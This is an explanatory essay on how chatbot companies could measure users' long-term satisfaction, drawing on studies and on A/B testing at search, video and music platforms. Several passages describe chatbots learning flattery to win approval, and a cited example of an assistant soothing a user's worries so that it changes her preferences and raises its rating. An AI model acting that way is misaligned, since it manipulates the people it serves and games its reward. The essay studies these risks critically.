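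Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. All four improved on tests of chat quality and following instructions, though some gains were tiny. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on a test that compares chat replies, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. These results are more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' mixed results from training on rewritten replies, but they don't show that the users would have been more satisfied later.

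The next message also arrives too soon to reveal many outcomes. A programmer may come back in five minutes with an error message, but someone who asks for help with a resignation letter will probably take it and leave, so the method learns nothing from them. Users who do reply may only be expressing how they feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method optimises for what the user wants. If the user wants praise and responds happily to it, the model may learn to give more. Other methods have similar limits. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), collections of user feedback generally record reactions to individual turns or reduce them to an overall signal.

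### Advice about relationships and beliefs

Researchers can collect delayed feedback about personal advice, but it is hard to interpret. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned for a survey two to three weeks later, and 76% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice. A chatbot company would probably get a far lower response rate, since these participants came from a site for paid research.

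The survey also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the control group, so it isn't good evidence that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or may give the answer they think the researchers want. Discussing a personal problem had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

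A company that trained on these answers might therefore teach its chatbot to give advice that people are likely to follow, whether or not it helps them. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice when the conversation contained more flattery. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that flattery could still earn a reward weeks later. Unlike a television's resolution, the outcome here depends partly on the chatbot's reply.

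The chatbot may also change the person who gives the rating. In an earlier theoretical paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her. She ends up eating badly and is truly happy with the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

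In the terms used earlier, the value of an outcome also depends on the user's preferences, θ, so U(s, a) is really U(s, a; θ). Liang and colleagues treat θ as fixed. If the reply can change it, the hindsight rating becomes

average of U(s, a; θ(y)), with s drawn from p(s)

and the chatbot can once again raise its rating by working on the user instead of giving better advice. Showing Alice her medical results would correct a false belief about her health, but not a change in how much she cares about it. The problem is even harder to spot when a user never comes to regret a false belief, as with the Claude users who still believed in conspiracies.

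A company might try to avoid this by judging the outcome by what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues show that this can also go wrong. If a man who uses a therapy chatbot starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They don't think the task is hopeless, since people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

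Asking raters to think about the long term before they judge would cost less than waiting for the outcome. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a study in which people rank advice once by what the person asking would most want now and once by what would help them make progress. Raters who don't have the problem themselves may be harder to flatter than the person asking. But the paper describes the longer-term benefit as "anticipated rather than observed", so a persuasive reply could still lead raters to overestimate it.

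Anderson and colleagues propose waiting days or weeks, then asking users who opt in how things turned out. They would use the answers first to evaluate chatbots, and to train them only after checking that the answers are valid. They also suggest comparing whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they lead to. If someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a date who has stopped replying is still interested, each reassuring reply may be reasonable, but weeks of reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. Comparing whole conversations would capture this effect without requiring anyone to decide which reply caused it.

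Follow-ups raise privacy problems. To ask someone a month later about leaving their husband, for example, a company has to keep a record that they were considering it. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and want companies to collect as little as possible. The answers will also be sparse and biased towards people willing to reply. They may be more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for scoring single replies, because averaging over thousands of randomly assigned users removes much of the noise in individual answers.

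## Predicting long-term satisfaction from early signals

A chatbot company can't wait months for a follow-up survey every time it wants to change its model. Search, video and music services have dealt with the same problem for longer. The largest run more than 10,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical test lasts three days to three months, but the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from early signals. Some also run a few much longer experiments to find out which signals they can trust.

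### How Google measured ad blindness

If a search page shows more ads, people click on more of them that day. If the ads are poor, though, people gradually learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. People also learn to pay more attention to ads when the ads are good. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change.

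An ordinary three-month A/B test can't isolate the effect of earlier ads, because the difference between the groups also includes the effect of today's ads. Today's ads usually have a much larger effect, which also shifts with the season and with other updates to the system.

Google's first solution was to add a *post-period*. For months, one group sees the old ads while another sees the new ones. Then, in the post-period, both groups see identical ads, so any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they learned earlier. The drawback is that researchers have to wait until the end for a result.

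The second solution adds another group that sees the new ads. Google redraws this group every day from a large pool of users who normally see the old ones. On any given day, one group has seen the new ads for months while the other is nearly new to them, so comparing the two shows the learning as it happens.

Suppose a new version shows 20% more ads. People who are new to it click on each ad as often as before, so total clicks rise by 20%. People who have seen it for months click on each ad 10% less often, so the lasting gain is 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If they had learned to click 20% less often, the extra ads would have reduced total clicks by 4%.

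For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the learning roughly followed the same curve:

learning after t days = L · (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual change in how readily people click, and k is the speed at which they learn. L differed among the ten changes, but a single k fitted them all reasonably well, so a company can estimate L before people have finished learning. If half of the learning happens in 30 days, a 90-day study captures 87.5% of it, and a measured drop of 7% implies an eventual drop of 8%.

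*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that what people learned about ads depended on how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Google could measure both in a short test, so the team built a model that used these measurements to predict what people would learn. In 2011 the company changed its formula for ranking ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

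The study measured how willing people were to click on ads, which is behaviour rather than satisfaction. But chatbot companies could use a post-period to test whether flattery changes users. One group would use a flattering version for three months while another used a candid one, and then both would use the same model for two weeks. If the group that had used the flattering version then rated candid replies lower or checked fewer answers than the other group, the earlier version would be the cause. The daily comparison would be harder to copy, because people would notice if their chatbot's personality changed for a day.

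### Combining early measures into a forecast

Google's model forecast a slow effect from early measures. Economists have a general method for this, the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measures into a single prediction of a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using only employment rates from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had used the full nine years of data.

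Write S for the early measures and Y for the later outcome. Past data provide h(S), the average outcome among people with early measures S. Then

estimated long-run effect = average h(S) with the new version − average h(S) with the old version

Predicting a later outcome from early measures is valid only if people with the same early measures have the same prospects, whichever version they used. Athey and colleagues state this condition more formally. The relationship between early measures and outcomes must also be the same in the test as in the past data.

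A flattering chatbot could easily break the first condition. Suppose that, in the past, 60% of users who were pleased in their first week were satisfied six months later, compared with 30% of everyone else. A new, flattering version pleases more people in the first week, but it also approves of bad plans. After those plans fail, satisfaction is ten points lower than forecast in both groups.

| | Old version | Flattering version |
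|---|---|---|
| Pleased in the first week | 50% | 70% |
| Forecast to be satisfied after six months | 45% | 51% |
| Actually satisfied after six months | 45% | 41% |

The index predicts a gain of six points, but the actual result is a loss of four. The company could fix this by adding an early measure of whether the advice was sound, such as expert ratings, but it would first have to suspect that bad advice was the problem.

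The second condition fails when a company tries to raise the early measures directly. One participant in the workshop described a service where people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the service then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day activity without necessarily affecting 60-day activity. Training a chatbot to maximise a surrogate index would probably produce similar tricks without anyone designing them. It is safer to use the index only to choose between a few finished versions.

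Past data can also mislead if the early measures weren't randomly assigned. Sigerson and colleagues note that people with more free time use a service more both now and later, which makes early use look more influential than it is. Meta's correlation between heart reactions and retention has the same weakness.

### When early results point the wrong way

Most workshop participants thought that early positive effects seldom become negative later. Researchers at Microsoft had looked for a statistically significant result that reversed and couldn't find one.

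*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test at Netflix, which used 14 days of data to predict the results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The paper reports that the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the predictions, 79% had a clearly positive effect after 63 days and none was clearly harmful. They included 65% of the versions that deserved launching.

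The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, so a forecast that always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The figure also seems slightly too high. The forecast found no clear effect in 86.5% of cases, so it must have disagreed with the 63-day results at least 7.5% of the time. The method is still useful to a company that runs many tests. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the good versions the forecast missed, but because these tests are shorter, it could run up to four times as many.

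Netflix has also replaced the early metric it uses to judge new versions with a combination of metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much its main long-term metric would have gained if it had used each measure to choose which versions to launch. The gain would have been larger with the new combination.

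These results are reassuring about typical changes to a video service, but the known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

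Flattery is more like clickbait than like a typical change to Netflix's recommendations, because people may like it before they discover how it harms them. A chatbot company therefore shouldn't assume that early results predict long-term satisfaction as reliably for a more sycophantic model as for, say, a faster one.

### Spotify's sixty-day forecasts

Spotify goes further and uses forecasts to decide what to recommend. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, explain that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Spotify therefore scores each podcast as

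chance that the user tries it × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

If 10% of users would try a podcast and those users would listen on three days, it scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If only 5% would try another podcast but would listen on 12 days, it scores 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and ranks higher. In one A/B test, ranking podcasts this way increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

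Maystre and colleagues compare the difficulty of measuring one recommendation's effect on someone's total use to that of measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects their lifelong health. They avoided this difficulty by tracking only how much people listened to the recommended podcast. A chatbot company could likewise follow up on specific help, such as by checking whether a program its chatbot wrote still runs a month later. This is much harder for advice about a relationship, because many other things influence the outcome.

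Spotify also had no evidence about new podcasts under the 60-day measure. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) solved this by updating the forecast as each day's listening data came in. In a large A/B test, this increased 60-day listening per recommendation by over 50% for recent releases and over 10% for all podcasts. People tried slightly fewer podcasts overall, so a company that counted only first listens would have rejected the change.

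In simulations with real listening data, the updated forecasts did nearly as well as a hypothetical method that could see all 60 days of data immediately. Forecasts based only on whether people came back the next day did much worse. But the method relied on complete 60-day records for older podcasts, and without them it was about as slow as waiting out the 60 days. Chatbot companies have plenty of records of who came back, but to forecast later satisfaction this way, they would first have to survey users about it for months.

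### Asking viewers what was worth watching

YouTube already collects users' opinions on a large scale. According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, it originally relied on clicks, then added watch time in 2012, after which views immediately fell by 20%. But people can regret what they watch, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime." Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and tests it on answers held out of training.

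Such predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at about 0.2, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Predictions like these are too weak to establish whether one person liked one video, but they can still improve a ranking on average across millions of views.

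Survey wording also matters. Participants had trouble getting ratings other than four or five on a five-point scale, and asking whether something was "worth your time" didn't distinguish the good from the very good. YouTube once tried offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". A chatbot company would have the same problem if it asked whether advice had been helpful.

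Survey answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, shows its one-click survey on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The survey question is about satisfaction, but it appears after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it measures immediate approval.

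The people who answer surveys aren't typical either. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, found that people were more likely to answer a survey about something they had liked. The paper corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 keen users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 3% answer, and 1,000 occasional users, of whom 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. It gets 40 answers, 29 of them from satisfied users, so the satisfaction rate appears to be 72.5%. Weighting each answer by one over its group's response rate gives the true figure of 65%. When Google used the corrected predictions to rank recommendations, people had fewer unsatisfying experiences.

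Weighting works only if the company can predict who will answer. If happy people are more likely to respond than unhappy people who otherwise look the same, the bias remains. Even a perfect survey of satisfaction wouldn't show whether a video is accurate. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it has human evaluators assess accuracy and gives their judgements priority over satisfaction.

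AI answers also make satisfaction harder to predict because they change what people's behaviour means. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI summaries that appear above search results. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page suggests that it was useful. When the page is listed below an AI summary, the same behaviour may mean that the summary left something out or made the person curious to read more. The researchers trained a language model to interpret each action in context and then predict the user's rating, using 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine in which users had rated the summary from one to five. The model predicted these ratings better than the comparison methods did, but users gave them at the time of the search, so they measured only immediate satisfaction.

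### Is retention a good target?

OpenAI, Chai and Slingshot AI have reported tracking whether users come back. This makes sense because people often decide whether to return after finding out whether earlier help was any good. Retention can also reveal problems that could be mistaken for success if only activity were counted. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which might have looked like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

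However, retention reflects habit as well as satisfaction. Maystre and colleagues aim to build "listening habits" because they think recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction through these habits. That seems reasonable for a weekly podcast, which people can easily drop when they get bored, but less so for a chatbot that someone consults before every decision. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and users like these could raise retention for months.

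Good help can also make people leave. Someone who used a chatbot to get through a divorce may have no reason to talk to it a year later, but might still be using it if it had encouraged them to keep brooding. It is also harder to leave a chatbot that has stored years of conversations, so a company could improve retention by making it difficult to switch.

YouTube's valued watchtime suggests that a better measure would be to count returns only when users are glad they came back, and to ask people who left why they did. The numbers below are invented.

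| Per 100 users, after three months | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it and glad | 42 | 36 |
| Still using it but not glad | 8 | 24 |
| Left because they had what they needed | 20 | 10 |
| Left dissatisfied | 30 | 30 |

Version B has higher retention than version A (60% against 50%) but fewer satisfied users (46 against 62). People who left are hard to survey because they no longer open the app, but excluding them would favour whichever version is harder to quit.

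### Four ways to find out later

Companies have several ways to learn what happened after the first reaction, with different weaknesses.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Response bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed survey | Low, though it annoys users | Weeks or months | High, because unhappy users may have left | Moderate, because a persuasive chatbot can still influence the answers |
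| Long-running control group | High, because the company must maintain a second version | Months or years | Low when measuring behaviour | Low if the outcome is well chosen, high if it is only use |
| Sampled follow-up interviews | High per person | Weeks or months | High, because few people agree to talk | Low, because an interviewer can check the story |
| Questions about regret | Low | Until the consequences are known | High, because people defend their own decisions | Moderate, because a chatbot can hide mistakes or discourage any risk |

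A control group provides a fair comparison for the results of surveys, interviews and questions about regret. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group, whose members see none of the changes under test, to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long time. Without such a group, a company that found 10% of its users regretted some advice wouldn't know whether another version would have done better.

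Large companies have enough users to run the surveys. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied after a month, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two versions. It needs about 33,000 responses for each version. If 2% of people respond, it has to survey 1.65 million users of each. The total, 3.3 million, is about 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

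With so few people answering, a small change in who responds can create a false result. If flattery led one more satisfied user out of every 500 people surveyed to answer, the response rate would rise from 2% to 2.2%, and measured satisfaction would rise from 70% to 72.7%, even though no one had become more satisfied. The company should pay a smaller random sample to respond, which would raise the response rate and make this error less likely.

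Interviews are too expensive for comparing versions, but they can reveal things that a survey can't. An interviewer could tell someone that the chatbot's advice was wrong and then ask what they think of it, which comes closest to measuring reflective endorsement. A few hundred interviews could show how often satisfied users are misinformed, and so how far to trust the surveys. Questions about regret work better for purchases and messages than for beliefs, because people know what they bought or sent and what came of it.

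### A control group for chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot makers may have a similar forecasting problem when they adjust a model or its system prompt. One difference is that companies often replace chatbot models within months, so a company that kept some users on an old model for two years would mostly learn that newer models are more capable.

A more informative experiment would keep the training signal fixed instead of the model. For each release, the company would train a second copy without thumbs ratings or engagement and give it to the same randomly chosen users each time. After a year, both groups would have had equally modern chatbots, so the difference between the groups would show the effect of training on approval. This resembles Facebook's test of removing its penalties for clickbait. The experiment would require extra training and safety testing for every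 release, and if training on approval benefited users, the control group would have missed out.

The company could also use these long comparisons to check its forecasts. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Learning the index from experiments alone takes at least one experiment per component, so an index of five early measures would need at least five. A company that is just starting would do better to pick one or two simple measures, such as a one-month survey, and test whether they predict what users say after a year.
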